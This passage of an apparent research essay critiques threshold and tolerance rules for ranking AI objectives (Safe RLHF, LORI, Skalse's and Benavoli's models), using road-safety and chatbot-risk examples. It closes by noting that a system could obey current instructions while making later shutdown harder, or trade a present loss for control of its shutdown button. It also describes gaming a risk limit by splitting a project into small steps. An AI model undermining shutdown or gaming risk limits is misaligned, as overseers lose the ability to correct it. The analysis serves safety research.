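The chatbot also has to estimate these risks, and its errors may be much larger than the differences between the risks. If it estimates a risk of 1.1 in a million for one answer and 1.2 in a million for another, the strict rule chooses the first, even if the difference is only noise. The highest priority then decides every choice, often because of estimation errors.

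Designers can let the lower criteria count again by applying thresholds, such as treating every risk below 1 in a million as zero. Hüyük and colleagues use this kind of threshold in their cancer example, where a white blood cell count above 5 is no better than 5. The resulting preferences stay transitive because the threshold adjusts each option's value before any comparison.

But small risks add up. A chatbot that writes 10 million responses, each with a risk just under 1 in a million, would commit nearly ten violations on average, and under this rule it would take all of those risks for the slightest gain in helpfulness. A planner could also get around the limit by splitting one risky project into many steps that each fall below it. A limit on the average over all responses, as in Safe RLHF, adds these risks together, but a policy can then give a few very dangerous responses as long as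 the rest are safe enough.

Designers can instead ignore small differences between options, as in Tversky's rule. But if the official ignores differences of less than one expected life, money takes priority over lives below that threshold, and she would give up 0.9 of an expected life to save a dollar.

This rule can also make preferences circular, as it did with the earlier schemes that save 3.2 lives and \$2 million, 2.6 lives and \$4 million, and 2 lives and \$6 million. If the official starts with the first and someone offers her the other two in turn, she accepts both swaps. She has then given up 1.2 lives for \$4 million, a trade she would refuse if someone offered it directly.

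LORI's tolerances can produce such circles too. In a three-option example from Hüyük and colleagues, the model predicts a 53% chance of choosing the first over the second, 53% for the second over the third, and 56% for the third over the first, if it splits complete ties evenly. They count this as an advantage, because no single reward can describe a person who chooses that way. It is a problem for someone training a policy, because every option loses to another and none is best.

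Skalse and colleagues' algorithms measure the tolerance from the best available option, so at least one option always qualifies. With a tolerance of one life, the official would compare the three road schemes with the one that saves 3.2 lives. The scheme that saves 2 lives falls more than one life short, so she would pick the one that saves 2.6 lives and \$4 million. If the scheme that saves 3.2 lives were unavailable, the scheme that saves 2 lives and \$6 million would be within the tolerance, and she would pick that instead. Her choice between these two schemes depends on whether a third is available, even though she would not choose it.

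Benavoli and colleagues think that shutdown mostly avoids these problems because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences, as they do when an autopilot hands control to a human pilot. In their model, obeying is also a yes/no property of the action, not a probability. Most actions therefore tie on the first utility, and the second can break the tie without a threshold.

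This works only if the first utility excludes indirect effects. An action today might slightly change the chance that the system obeys an instruction next month. If the first utility includes that chance, nearly all actions differ in first utility and the tiny-risk problem returns. But if that chance is left out, the system could obey every current instruction while making later ones harder to enforce. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a system might accept a loss now to gain control of its shutdown button later, and their model does not yet include time.
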